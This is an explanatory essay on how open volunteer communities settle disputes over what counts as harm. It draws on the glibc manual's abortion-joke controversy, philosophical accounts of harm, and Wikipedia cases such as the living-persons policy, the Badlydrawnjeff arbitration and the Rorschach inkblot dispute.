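# How open volunteer communities settle disputes over what counts as harm

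## What is being disputed when a community argues about harm?

Wikipedia, free-software projects and many online forums depend on volunteers to write the material, check one another's work and decide what stays. As part of this work, volunteers judge whether things such as a sentence in a biography, a picture or a remark to another contributor do harm. They sometimes agree on all the facts of a case but disagree about whether to call it harm. These communities have built their own procedures for such disagreements, which do not always produce an answer.

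One such argument began on 28 April 2018 on the mailing list of the GNU C Library, or glibc, a set of basic functions that most Linux programs rely on. In *Delete abortion joke*, a participant using the name rain1 (2018) proposed cutting a joke from the library's manual. The joke concerned the `abort` function, which ends a running program. Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project that glibc belongs to, had long before added a mock warning that federal censorship rules might stop the manual from telling readers about the function. The joke was aimed at a US policy that denies foreign aid to clinics if they inform patients about abortion.

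Developers removed the joke within days, and Stallman objected. Carlos O'Donell, one of the library's maintainers, answered that the joke could make some readers relive a traumatic memory and "can do harm" to people who don't expect such a thing in a technical manual. Stallman (2018) replied that his critics were worrying about "hypothetical people" and ended, "My decision is to keep the joke." Another developer, Alexandre Oliva, put the text back. A second attempt to remove it that November also failed, Jake Edge (2018) reported in *A "joke" in the glibc manual* for the Linux news site LWN. In October 2019 Stallman (2019) still wrote that he had told the maintainers not to delete it. That month Florian Weimer (2019) deleted it because, he said, it confused readers, misled them about what the function does, and made inappropriate use of women's reproductive health, though he did not use the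 word "harm".

### Four questions in one argument

The people on that list were arguing at once about whether the joke had upset anyone, whether that sort of upset counts as harm, whether something else outweighs the harm if it does, and who is entitled to decide.

There was little evidence that the joke had harmed anyone. A commenter on Edge's article pointed out that nobody had come forward to say it had triggered their trauma. Oliva came closest, writing that he did have traumatic memories of the subject, but that the function's name alone was enough to bring them back.

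Whether such distress is harm is a definitional dispute, meaning a disagreement about whether a kind of act or outcome counts as harm rather than whether it happened. Another witness would not settle it. Rich Felker, who supported the joke's politics, called the joke harmful in the same thread because the subject of abortion can remind readers of a forced pregnancy, a medical emergency or pressure from someone with power over them. Stallman thought this missed what the joke was about. He wrote that it mocked a gag rule, which is "not directly personal".

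Both sides also weighed consequences. Stallman held that criticising censorship is good anywhere, and that experience showed the manual did not drive many people away. rain1 answered that few people would read Stallman's views in a library manual compared with his own website, so his cause would lose little if the passage were removed. Wikipedia's editors had to weigh similar consequences when psychologists objected to its inkblot images.

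The dispute was also about authority. Stallman wrote that, as head of the GNU Project, he was in charge of what its manuals include and of the criteria for deciding. One developer replied (2018) by quoting the library's own rules, which describe a project run mostly by consensus. If Stallman was right, his authority would settle what the manual includes, but it would give O'Donell no reason to change his mind about harm.

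### What "harm" can mean

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defines harming a person as blocking or thwarting one of their interests, which philosophers often shorten to "a setback to interests". A person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it and stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests are in things nearly every life needs, such as health and enough money. Others are in long-range aims, such as raising a family or writing a book. Strong feeling about an outcome is not enough to give someone an interest in it, so a football fan with no money on the match may take defeat hard but has usually suffered only disappointment.

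By this test, the glibc joke harms a reader whose health suffers from reliving a trauma, but not one who winces and reads on. Feinberg also asks whose interest is at stake. A bystander who sees a hit-and-run driver knock down a stranger may be very upset, but the driver has harmed only the stranger. The victim's loving parent would be harmed too, because the parent has a lasting stake in the child's welfare. Most of those who wanted the joke gone were speaking for other readers. Their case can still be sound, but it has to rest on what happens to those readers, not on the advocates' own indignation.

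A second account compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Nathan Hanna's *Harm* (2015) defines this formally. For an event *e* and a person *S*, *W*(*e*) is how well *S* fares as a result of *e*, and *W*(not-*e*) is how well *S* fares in the closest possible world without it. Then *e* is harmful to *S* overall if and only if *W*(not-*e*) > *W*(*e*). If a false accusation on a website costs a teacher her job, it harms her because without it she would still be teaching. Oliva's argument about the joke makes the same comparison. By the time he reaches the joke, the function's name has already brought everything back, so deleting the joke would leave him no better off.

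The standard objection to the comparative account concerns cases with back-up causes, which philosophers call preemption. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. Because he would have died anyway, the comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe. Similarly, suppose the joke in the manual brings back a reader's memory, but the function's name would have done so a line later. On the comparative account the joke did no harm, even though it caused the damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* proposes setting out which event produced the result and when. This shows the parties what they disagree about, though it does not force a single verdict.

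In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues that the comparative account gets most ordinary cases of harm wrong as well. He thinks objections like the Batman case have limited force because they concern special cases.

Harm also differs from offence. John Stuart Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* interprets this harm as a direct invasion of someone's rights, which leaves little room for psychological injury. Feinberg thought Mill's principle too narrow and added an offence principle: the law may also restrict conduct that causes serious offence, though with lighter penalties. The case for restriction depends on the intensity of the offence, the number of people it affects,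 the speaker's motives, the social value of the speech and, above all, how easily people can avoid it. Feinberg would never ban a book for being offensive, because a reader can close it. He was readier to restrict a planned Nazi march through Skokie, a largely Jewish community in Illinois, because residents could not easily escape a message aimed at them.

Participants in the glibc thread also argued over whether readers could avoid the joke. O'Donell complained partly that nobody looking up a function expects to encounter the subject, and Stallman offered to put a warning at the start of the section. Some opponents of the joke denied that offence was the issue. In *Who controls glibc?*, the commenter mjg59 (2018) observed that a remark can distress him by reminding him of someone he has recently lost, without being offensive. He considered such a remark inconsiderate if the speaker knew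 it would distress him, and he objected to the joke on those grounds.

Mill and Feinberg asked when the state may use force. Cutting a paragraph from a manual needs much less justification, and Weimer could justify it without proving that the paragraph harmed anyone.

### Why the word stays in dispute

W. B. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes over a word never end but are still genuine, with respectable arguments on each side. He imagined a championship without scores, judges or a final. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction or spin, and "the champions" are whichever team plays best. Every team's supporters call their own side the champions. They disagree as much about what good play is as about who is playing well.

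Gallie sets four conditions for an essentially contested concept. It refers to a valued achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders, and changing circumstances can alter the achievement unpredictably. He adds, as a defining feature, that each party knows others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

Harm meets most of Gallie's criteria for an essentially contested concept, but it is not a valued achievement, so applying the term to it stretches his idea. "Inclusiveness" is a closer match, and it also came up on the glibc list. Ryan Arnold, one of the library's stewards, gave it as his reason for not defending the joke. Stallman replied that inclusiveness means rejecting bigotry and should not be taken to mean political neutrality.

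Gallie also considered the objection that the parties may be using one word for two different things and would stop arguing if they noticed. He answered that they share a concept only if each side's use derives from an exemplar whose authority they all accept. A community can apply this test to its own dispute. If its members can name a clear case of harm that they all recognise, they are disagreeing about how far the concept extends. Otherwise, they would do better to say what they mean without using the word "harm".

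What counts as harm has also changed over time. In *Concept Creep* (2016) the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of negative experiences and behaviour have widened outward to new kinds of phenomena and downward to milder ones. He examined abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. In the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term has since spread outward to adults at work, shunning and online messages, and downward to unintended or one-off acts.

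Those were case studies, and later tests have had mixed results. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which words such as "bullying" and "trauma" became relatively more frequent and some concepts broadened. But a pooled analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual found no general loosening of diagnostic criteria, although the definitions of autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder did expand.

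In these studies, people who define bullying broadly also tend to define trauma and prejudice broadly. Broad definitions are more common among women, political liberals and empathic people but, contrary to popular belief, not among the young. If volunteers resemble the participants, the same members will tend to be on the same side in one dispute after another.

Haslam thought widening had mixed effects. It brings neglected suffering to light, but it may also trivialise severe harm and constrain what people feel able to say. Mina Cikara's *Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment* (2016) emphasised the benefits more, arguing that a label reduces uncertainty and the distress it causes, so a wider concept can leave people better able to act. The widening does not seem limited to the left. *Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right* examined categories that matter more to conservatives and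 found evidence of a similar expansion.

### Who decides, and by what steps

On Wikipedia, anyone who changes a page is an editor. Administrators are editors with extra powers, such as deleting pages. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and modify, contributors propose changes and maintainers decide which to accept. Moderators of discussion forums remove posts and exclude members. Many projects also have a code of conduct, which is written rules on how participants may treat one another.

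Wikipedia's basic method is consensus, meaning that editors decide by weighing arguments under policy, not by counting votes. When one editor undoes another's change to a page, the two argue it out on the page's public "talk" page. The glibc developers had not settled how much the number of supporters mattered. When Torvald Riegel pointed to 12 people in favor of removal, someone replied on the mailing list (2018) that 6 were opposed, and complained that he was treating the whole process as a vote.

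If discussion on the talk page fails, any editor can open a request for comment (RfC). MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* describes the steps. The editor drafts a question and invites the wider community to answer it. After 30 days a bot takes the notice down, whether or not the dispute is settled. An uninvolved editor, usually an experienced one, may close the discussion with a summary of what the participants decided.

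Disputes on Wikipedia often end without anyone settling them. Researchers at MIT, the University of Michigan and the Wikimedia Foundation collected about 7,000 requests for comment (RfCs) from 2011 to 2017. Editors formally closed about 57 per cent, and about a third went stale without any formal or informal resolution. In interviews, ten editors who frequently close RfCs cited among the reasons vague or slanted opening questions, bickering that made threads too long to judge, and topics too obscure to attract outsiders. The figures are old, but these problems would also affect an argument over the meaning of a word.

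The Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers elected by editors, is the level above this. It makes binding rulings on editors' conduct on English Wikipedia, generally after other methods have failed. It can restrict or ban an editor who fights unfairly over an article, but it does not decide what the article says.

The least visible device is the default rule, which determines what happens while a dispute is open or if it ends without agreement. Wikipedia has two ways of deleting an ordinary article, with opposite defaults. Under "proposed deletion", the article is deleted if nobody objects within seven days, while under "articles for deletion", where editors debate the case, the article stays if they cannot agree.

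In the glibc dispute, the two sides assumed different defaults, and either one would have decided the outcome. Oliva (2018) held that the joke should stay in the manual as long as there was no consensus on the larger issue. Zack Weinberg treated the removal as done and told Stallman to find someone else if he wanted it reversed.

### How volunteers differ from a court or a company

Courts can compel people to appear and companies can give their staff orders, but volunteers can walk away. In May 2018, the month he got his way over the joke, Oliva wrote that contributing to glibc had become too painful because the consensus rules were vague and unevenly applied. He added that this was not about that year's episode. A GNU maintainer commenting under Edge's article said that GNOME, a desktop environment, had left GNU "for all practical purposes", and blamed authoritarian leadership. The possibility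 that volunteers will leave also limits a founder's power. One contributor replied to Oliva (2018) that without the community there is no successful glibc.

Volunteers are also unpaid, so the dull work of settling disputes falls to whoever is willing to do it. Amy Zhang, one of the RfC researchers, told MIT News that there is a shortage of people to close discussions, especially long and consequential ones. Some open source contributors are paid, however. O'Donell, Weimer and Riegel wrote from addresses at the software company Red Hat, and Oliva's signature gave his job there. An engineer employed this way is less free to leave a project than a hobbyist.

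Most of the argument takes place in public. The main glibc thread runs to 268 messages, and anyone can read who said what, which few companies would allow for an internal dispute. But some discussion happens on private lists. When Stallman issued guidelines on kind communication in 2018, one GNU maintainer complained under Edge's article that Stallman had written them alone and without discussion. Another commenter replied that people had discussed them at length on GNU's internal lists, and that significant parts seemed to come directly from maintainers' suggestions. The maintainer conceded that there had been discussion and that it had perhaps influenced Stallman somewhat, but thought it a stretch to trace the text directly to those suggestions. The list was private, which the maintainer regretted, so other readers couldn't check who was right.

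## How does Wikipedia decide whether an article harms the person it describes?

The glibc developers argued about readers whom nobody could name, but a Wikipedia biography concerns a particular person, who usually did not ask for it and has to live with what an employer or a new neighbour finds there. Editors often disagree about whether and how much an article hurts its subject. They agree more easily on whether newspapers, books and other independent publications have covered that person in any depth. Such coverage is the main requirement for notability, Wikipedia's test for whether a subject gets its own article. Editors have used this test to end many arguments about harm without having to define the term.

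### The Seigenthaler hoax

On 26 May 2005 someone without an account created a short article about John Seigenthaler, a veteran American newspaperman and former aide to Robert Kennedy. According to the article, people had for a time thought he was directly involved in the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers. Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" but left the accusation in place. A friend alerted Seigenthaler in September. Two websites that republished Wikipedia's text still carried the accusation some weeks after Wikipedia had removed it. In November Seigenthaler wrote about the article in *USA Today*, calling it "Internet character assassination". In December a man who worked for a delivery company in Nashville admitted writing the Wikipedia article and said he had meant it as a joke for a colleague.

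The hoax caused no dispute over what counts as harm, because a false accusation of murder is harmful by any definition. The failure was in the checking. Later that December, editors created Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, which sets stricter rules for material about people who are alive. *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?*, an article in Edit History, a newsletter about Wikipedia, traces the policy to this case. The policy's central rule is that editors must immediately remove contentious material about a living person if it has no source or a poor one, without discussing it first, even if the material is flattering.

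Requiring reliable sources helps protect people from false claims, but it doesn't help someone who wants a true story forgotten when good newspapers have properly reported it.

The notability guideline, which editors introduced in September 2006, offered a way to deal with some of those stories. Around the same time, worries were growing about biographies of living people. In response, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales added a line to a core policy saying that Wikipedia is not a newspaper, and especially not a tabloid. He wanted editors to judge whether a topic would matter in the long run. He was unsure whether they would accept the change, but within weeks they had refined and extended it. Concern for living people was therefore part of the thinking from early on, although the notability guideline deals only with coverage.

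### People known for one unwanted event

In spring 2007 an editor proposed deleting an article about a Chinese teenager whose photograph had become an internet joke. Strangers had pasted the picture, taken when the subject was 16, into various scenes and invented nicknames about the teenager's weight. English-language newspapers covered the story three years later, mostly as an example in reports on the Chinese government's efforts to regulate online humour. By then the subject was an adult and had cooperated with the press, apparently with a sense of "making the best of the situation", according to *Admin restored after desysopping; dispute centers on suitability of certain biographies* in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about their own site.

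Editors could argue for deleting the article because strangers had ridiculed a child and an encyclopedia entry would prolong the ridicule, or for keeping it because the press had covered the story and an adult had talked to reporters.

More cases followed within weeks. An administrator deleted the articles on two boys whom police had recovered from an alleged kidnapper that January. Other administrators deleted articles about children who had been victims of kidnapping, abuse or murder, or who had rare medical conditions. Opponents challenged several of these deletions at deletion review, the page where editors can object to a deletion, but mostly failed to get the articles restored. The boys' names became redirects to the article on the accused man. Administrators locked the redirects and kept the old text hidden.

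The redirects gave each side much of what it wanted. Wikipedia kept its account of a crime that the press had covered heavily, and neither boy had his own page. Editors could support the redirects without agreeing on whether the original articles had done any harm.

The living-persons policy now has a general rule for people known for a single event. Editors should normally avoid a separate article if three conditions all hold: reliable sources cover the person only in connection with that event, the person is otherwise low-profile and likely to stay so, and either the event is not significant or the person's part in it was small or poorly documented. John Hinckley Jr., who tried to assassinate Ronald Reagan, has his own article because the event was significant and his role in it was substantial and well documented. The stated reason for the rule is that a biography of someone known for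 one event can give that event undue weight, which conflicts with Wikipedia's commitment to neutrality, so editors can accept this reason even if they dismiss arguments about harm.

Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, which is advice rather than policy, warns about "pseudo-biographies". An editor who has only one event to write about tends to pad the article with the person's date of birth, family background, hobbies and jobs. These are the details a private person is most likely to want kept off the internet, and newspapers have seldom published them widely.

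Notability does not settle every complaint, though. It determines whether someone gets an article, but people also appear in articles about companies, crimes and schools. According to Wikipedia's *BLP problem*, a page where editors have collected possible remedies, the volunteers who answer the site's email estimated that about a fifth of problems concerning living people came from articles that are not biographies. One proposed remedy was to hide certain articles from search engines, which Wikipedia's software did not let editors do. Another was to let any living person opt out of having an article.

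### The Badlydrawnjeff ruling

The most persistent opponent of the 2007 deletions was Badlydrawnjeff, an "inclusionist", meaning an editor who wants Wikipedia to keep most articles. He tried to have the article about the Chinese teenager restored, led a request for comment about it, and asked the Arbitration Committee to take the case, but the committee declined.

On 23 May an administrator blocked Badlydrawnjeff from editing for 60 hours, citing disruption and about two hours of discussion in an administrators' chat room. The Signpost's *Controversy over biographies compounded when leading participant blocked* found that opinion in the chat had been mixed, with one participant repeatedly warning against a block. Another administrator soon lifted it, and the first apologised for a "relatively hasty and uninformed" decision. Within a day Doc glasgow, an editor on the other side, had asked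 for arbitration over Badlydrawnjeff's conduct, and this time the committee agreed.

By then the ordinary procedure had broken down. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2007) recorded that editors were reversing the outcomes of deletion reviews or opening new ones, and that they disagreed about whether the living-persons policy took priority over the review process.

In *Requests for arbitration/Badlydrawnjeff*, a case closed on 2 July 2007, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee held by 11 votes to 0 that articles should respect the basic human dignity of their subjects. The committee wrote that this mattered most for people known largely as somebody else's victims, and that editors must not take part in "prolonging the victimization". Both sides of the dispute could agree to that in general terms. Wikipedia's policy on living persons contains the same sentence about victimization.

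The editors disagreed about what did harm, so "do no harm" would have settled little as a moral instruction. The arbitrators, who passed it by 9 votes to 2, gave it a procedural meaning. When someone questions whether material about a living person is appropriate, it should be "removed until a decision to include it is reached". A third principle, which passed by 9 to 1, applied the same idea to whole articles. Any administrator may delete a biography of a living person if they believe that it and every earlier version of it significantly violate the policy. Others may contest the deletion, but nobody may restore the article without an actual consensus, and the burden of proof falls on those who want it back.

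So the committee turned "do no harm" into a default rule. Suppose one editor thinks that naming a kidnapped child prolongs the child's suffering, and another thinks one more page changes nothing because a thousand newspapers have already printed the name. The second editor is using the comparative account of harm, and may be right. If the default were to keep the name, it would stay while they argued, and permanently if they never agreed. Under the ruling, the name comes out without the first editor having to prove harm, and it stays out unless the second editor persuades enough people to restore it.

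Strictly speaking, the committee ruled only on conduct. But it also decided which side had to win the argument to get its way, and when the community is evenly split, that decides the result.

The argument for the new default is that leaving out a name by mistake does less harm than publishing one by mistake. A missing name can go back next week, and Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm points out that its absence in the meantime is unlikely to do much damage to Wikipedia's credibility. Administrators can still read a deleted page while they discuss it. A name that has been public for a month is much harder to take back, as the Seigenthaler hoax had shown when other sites kept carrying the text.

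However, the ruling let one administrator delete material that only a consensus could restore. It also protected careless or partisan objections as well as sincere ones, because questioning the material was enough to start the process. Badlydrawnjeff had complained about such deletions, made before any discussion, and the committee had now approved them.

### The proposal to delete when editors cannot agree

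The ruling left an inconsistency. An article that an administrator had deleted outright stayed deleted unless editors agreed to restore it, but in an ordinary deletion debate the same article would stay up unless editors agreed to delete it. When editors were evenly divided, the result depended on which process someone used first.

In April 2008 an editor called SlimVirgin proposed that Wikipedia delete a living person's biography after a deletion debate unless the person closing the discussion found a consensus to keep it, whether or not the subject had asked for deletion. This would have reversed the existing default. She had proposed a version the year before, after Wales mentioned the idea in an email, but that discussion ended without consensus, so the default did not change. The new proposal drew more than 300 comments in 48 hours, with about 70 per cent in favour, according to The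 Signpost's *BLP deletion rules discussed amidst controversial AFD*.

Kat Walsh supported the proposal as a small change that would not affect any article with a consensus behind it. She argued that Wikipedia was meant to record people's prominence without adding to it, and that editors should be careful with people "who are only barely public". JoshuaZ replied that administrators could already delete an article after a divided discussion if the arguments for deletion were strong enough. The proposal would go further and cause "many deletions where there are no actual concerns for the individuals in question". A minor politician's article would be deleted if equal numbers of editors were for and against deletion, even if it contained nothing unkind.

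Doc glasgow had just published a milder version. It let the administrator closing the debate choose whether to apply it to a little-known person, if there was reason to think that the article might distress its subject or that too few editors would care enough to keep it fair and accurate. This made the decision depend again on what counts as harm, which editors disagreed about. SlimVirgin's version avoided that by applying to everyone.

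The debate coincided with a test case, in which a lawyer who had served on Saddam Hussein's defence team wanted his article removed and was threatening legal action. The editor who nominated it for deletion wrote that if real people are suffering, "we do the right thing, and stop hurting them". Another replied that every statement came from extremely reliable sources, and that the lawyer should take up his disagreement with them. About 85 per cent of those commenting wanted to keep the article, and the proposed rule would not have affected it, because the rule applied only where there was no consensus. The lawyer may well have had more to lose from his article than many of the people the rule would have helped, but it mattered more that he was far better known.

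SlimVirgin's general reversal did not become the rule, and the old default still normally applies.

### Why editors dropped "do no harm"

An early version of Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons described "do no harm" as an important rule of thumb. The phrase later disappeared from the policy. According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, editors rejected the principle because they found it incompatible with the duty to write about every subject from a neutral point of view.

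An article that reports a politician's conviction for taking bribes harms the politician on both of the main definitions of harm. It sets back the politician's interests in reputation and future employment, and on the comparative account, the politician would be better off if the article had omitted the conviction. But Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to represent fairly all the significant views that reliable sources have published, and omitting the conviction would mislead readers. Taken literally, "do no harm" would have let people demand the removal of anything they wanted to hide.

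An editor who quotes "do no harm" in an argument makes the matter sound closed, and anyone who disagrees appears to favour harm. This is a problem even if, as defenders of the phrase could fairly say, nobody took it literally. The arbitrators had read it as an instruction about what to do while a question is open, which allows editors to put the conviction back in the article as soon as they agree.

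In May 2024 the policy's wording was that "the possibility of harm to living subjects must always be considered" when editors exercise judgement. Harm had become one consideration among others. Editors had dropped the slogan but kept much of the default that came with it, since the burden of evidence still lay with whoever added or restored material.

Otherwise, the living-persons policy depends on how public the person already is. If many reliable publications have documented an allegation against a public figure, it belongs in the article even if the subject hates it. For example, if several major newspapers report that a politician had an affair, the politician denies it, and a scandal follows, the article should report the allegation and the denial without stating that the affair happened. For relatively unknown people, editors should include only what is relevant to why the person received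 coverage, and take special care with anything that could damage a reputation. If a person complains about a published date of birth, editors can cut it back to the year.

Wikipedia's talk pages are public, so discussing harmful material there can also spread it. Editors are supposed to avoid repeating the allegations when they ask whether a link containing "serious allegations about subject" deserves a mention. In extreme cases, the essay advises moving the discussion to email, but warns that this makes decisions less transparent. The chat-room discussion before Badlydrawnjeff's block had shown how much resentment a lack of transparency can cause.

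### The inclusion test

The essay offers a three-part test for true, published facts whose value to an article is doubtful. Editors ask whether mainstream sources have reported the information over an extended period, whether it is definite and factual, and whether the article would give it no more weight than its importance in the person's life deserves. Including the information is reasonable if all three answers are yes, and editors should remove it if all three are no.

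The essay's example is Jenna Bush, a daughter of President George W. Bush, as her article stood in about 2008. Police had once arrested her for underage drinking. An editor could fairly include such an arrest in an article about a sitting politician, but would normally leave it out for someone known mainly because of her father. However, the arrest was a fact rather than a rumour, and the mainstream press had covered it for more than a day or two. She had also received so much coverage for other things that an article could mention the arrest without letting it dominate. The test therefore supports including it briefly.

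Editors apply the test because of the possible harm to her, but its three questions are about sources and proportion, not how much the arrest embarrassed her. Strangers have some chance of agreeing on those.

A much harder case from 2007 involved an 18-year-old high-school pole vaulter in the United States. She received what The Signpost called a "wave of attention" after a blog posted her picture. The comments were mostly about her looks, and she called them demeaning. She and her parents then gave an interview to *The Washington Post*.

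The answer to the second question is yes, since nobody doubted that this had happened. The answer to the third is no, because she was otherwise known only for school athletics and the episode would dominate any article about her. The first is doubtful. One of the country's best-known newspapers, clearly a mainstream source, had covered the story, but the coverage was new and might well be fleeting. The essay has no rule for mixed answers.

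Editors debated whether to have an article at all, whether to cover only her athletics, and where, if anywhere, to put the episode. Covering only her sporting results would have left out the reason most people had heard of her, but including the episode would have repeated the attention she objected to. Her interview did not settle the question, because she may have been accepting publicity or trying to get some control over publicity she could not stop. The Chinese teenager's dealings with reporters raised the same doubt.

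One administrator suggested finding the people in such articles and asking what they thought. Others replied that contacting someone the press had arguably exploited could hurt them more. The same administrator briefly lost his powers that week after colleagues misread one of his comments as an offer to give a deleted article to a reporter, when he had been thinking of giving it to its subject.

The vaulter's case is clearer under the one-event rule in today's living-persons policy than under the test. The coverage concerned one episode, she was otherwise a private person, and a burst of blog comments is hardly a significant event, so under the rule there should be no article. But applying the rule means guessing that the person will remain low-profile, and an 18-year-old athlete might not.

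### When leaving an article out is the alleged harm

These rules all treat publication as the danger and omission as the safe course, but in 2025 critics of Wikipedia argued that omission was the danger. On 22 August a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, to death on a light-rail train in Charlotte, North Carolina. Surveillance video came out two weeks later and spread quickly, and the killing set off a national argument about crime. An editor nominated the Wikipedia article about the killing for deletion, within hours of its appearance, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Faces Backlash Over Attempt to Delete Page on Ukrainian Refugee's Killing*.

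Those who wanted the article deleted argued that the case was not notable. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *Editors At Wikipedia Descend Into Circular Firing Squad Over Charlotte Stabbing Article* quoted several of them. TiggerJay thought some people were trying to make the case bigger than it was, "just a random act of violence". Another pointed out that murders happen in the United States every day and that Wikipedia could not have an article on each. Vegan416 answered that few murders get so much national and international coverage. He had his own ideas about why this one did, but thought the reason did not matter: "If it captures a lot of global attention then it is notable".

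As in 2007, the notability standard let editors who would never have agreed about the politics of the case argue about the amount of coverage instead. They kept the article, which had gone through nearly 350 edits in just over a day, Fox News reported.

Outside Wikipedia, the nomination itself caused the anger. *Wikipedia editors are trying to scrub the record clean*, from Blaze News, another conservative outlet, accused editors of trying to remove any mention of the killing. It also complained that *The New York Times*, Reuters and *The Washington Post* had not yet reported on it. The second complaint is the better argument, because if notability depends on press coverage, whatever the large news organisations neglect will look unimportant on Wikipedia too, and a seemingly neutral test will reproduce their choices. The Week's *Wikipedia* summarised a related point by Sean Thomas in *The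 Spectator*, that search engines and AI systems draw heavily on Wikipedia, so any slant in an article spreads well beyond the site.

Whether deleting the article would have harmed anyone depends on what deletion is compared with. Zarutska was dead, but her family had a stake in how the public remembered her. If nobody had written the article, few people would say that Wikipedia had harmed them. Once it existed, though, they could reasonably have felt worse off if it was deleted. The living-persons policy can extend to people who have recently died, to protect their relatives from contentious or questionable material about the dead. But the policy covers what an article contains, and Wikipedia has no comparable rule about the hurt of being left out. Editors have to treat that as a question of notability or neutrality.

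The defenders' best point is that one editor's nomination only starts a discussion, which in this case ended with the article staying. Anyone can nominate an article, and killings with far less coverage go through the same process without making headlines. Stephen Harrison, who writes about Wikipedia for *Slate*, went further and accused the critics of bad faith. In a passage quoted by Molly White, he noted that when the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead that September, volunteers removed abusive edits from his article within minutes or seconds, and the outlets attacking Wikipedia did not report it. That may be a fair criticism of the outlets, but it does not answer the complaint about relying on the press.

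A second dispute was over whether to name the suspect. An editor removed his name under the living-persons policy, which says editors "must seriously consider not including" material suggesting that someone who is not a public figure has committed a crime, unless a court has convicted them. Critics objected that Wikipedia was shielding an alleged killer while its editors debated whether his victim deserved a page. The rule's defenders argued that the policy exists to protect living people like him, and that he had not been tried.

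The rule requires editors to consider leaving a name out, but it doesn't require them to omit it, and omitting a name achieves less the more widely the press has printed it. The article now names the accused man. Its title is still "Killing of Iryna Zarutska" because editors use "murder" in a title only after a conviction, as Edit History explains. In June 2026 a federal court found him incompetent to stand trial.

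## What does Wikipedia do when outside experts say an article is harmful?

Wikipedia's living-persons policy protects people whom an article describes, but the psychologists who objected to its article on the Rorschach test were worried about anyone who might one day have to take the test, whom the article doesn't mention.

The test consists of ten inkblots that the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published in 1921. A psychologist shows the cards one at a time, asks what the person sees, and codes each answer by features such as how well it fits the blot's shape and how common it is. Clinicians use the results to assess personality and mental illness, and courts sometimes rely on them. Psychologists tried for decades to keep the cards from the public, because someone who already knows them may prepare answers in advance.

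### The inkblots, 2005 to 2009

From 2005, psychologists and their supporters argued on the talk page of Wikipedia's Rorschach test article against showing an inkblot. Other editors saw no reason to leave a picture of the test out of an article about it, particularly as American copyright no longer covered the image. One proposed compromise was to hide the image unless readers chose to see it. In an informal straw poll, 15 editors opposed hiding it and 6 were in favour. Such polls are not binding on Wikipedia, so the losing side kept arguing.

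In June 2009 James Heilman, an emergency doctor in Moose Jaw, Saskatchewan, added all ten Rorschach plates to the article, along with the most common answers to each. He thought it was absurd to keep arguing over a single image. Editors reconsidered the arguments in a consensus review that year, and the plates stayed.

Two psychologists then complained to Heilman's local medical regulator, according to The Register's *Doctor investigated for posting inkblots to Wikipedia*. One of them, Andrea Kowaz of the College of Psychologists of British Columbia, said the posting would be "viewed as serious misconduct" if a psychologist had done it. The other said Heilman had disrespected colleagues in psychology and disparaged them in public. Heilman called the complaints "intimidation tactics".

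Kowaz concedes a good deal with this wording, since Heilman was not a psychologist and had never accepted that profession's duty of secrecy. The charge of disrespect concerns courtesy between professions and has little to do with patients. The regulator could discipline Heilman but could not keep the plates off Wikipedia, because any other editor could have put them back. Heilman stayed active on Wikipedia, and in 2015 its volunteers elected him to the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site.

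The inkblot dispute took four years to reach a result, but about a third of the 7,316 requests for comment from 2011 to 2017 that the MIT-led team examined did not reach one. The researchers trained a model to predict which requests would go stale. It was right about 75 per cent of the time, and was nearly as accurate within a week of the question being posted. When a discussion about a picture goes stale, the picture normally stays where it was, so an expert who wants it removed has to win the argument and find someone to close the discussion.

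### Three arguments about the plates

Editors who wanted to keep the plates asked for a published source proving that the images did harm, and said nobody had produced one. Wikipedia requires published sources for claims in its articles, and this stops people from getting their way by sounding alarmed. But it is an odd test for deciding whether to show a picture, because that decision is a matter of judgement and makes no factual claim.

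The psychologists lacked evidence of the harm they had to prove partly because they had been discouraged from measuring it. Lunde (2012) explains in *Bruk av internett-informasjon for å veilede voldelige innsatte*, a Norwegian thesis on coaching violent prisoners with material from the internet, that researchers had long been advised not to study coaching at all, since giving out information about how the tests work would be unethical.

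A sceptic could still ask why strangers should take the psychologists' word, since some psychologists doubted that the test lost much by being spoiled. When the row reached the newspapers, Yam's *Are Rorschach tests really any good?* pointed readers to a 2005 article in which Scott Lilienfeld, James Wood and Howard Garb argued that the test was not particularly effective. If they were right, spoiling it does little harm, and might even help people whom a court would otherwise have judged by it.

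Heilman compared the plates to an eye chart, which opticians still find useful even though anyone can memorise it. The comparison works for patients who want glasses, because they have no reason to cheat, but a parent in a custody case is more like a driver with failing sight who needs to keep a licence.

That parent is also a problem for editors who held that readers' psychological care is outside Wikipedia's task. They had a strong case about the readers themselves, since an encyclopedia cannot know who is about to see a psychologist, and readers choose to open the article. But if a parent studies the answers and wins custody by looking healthier than they are, a child who has read nothing is worse off. On Feinberg's definition that is a setback to the child's interests, and the parent's choice to read the article does not justify it.

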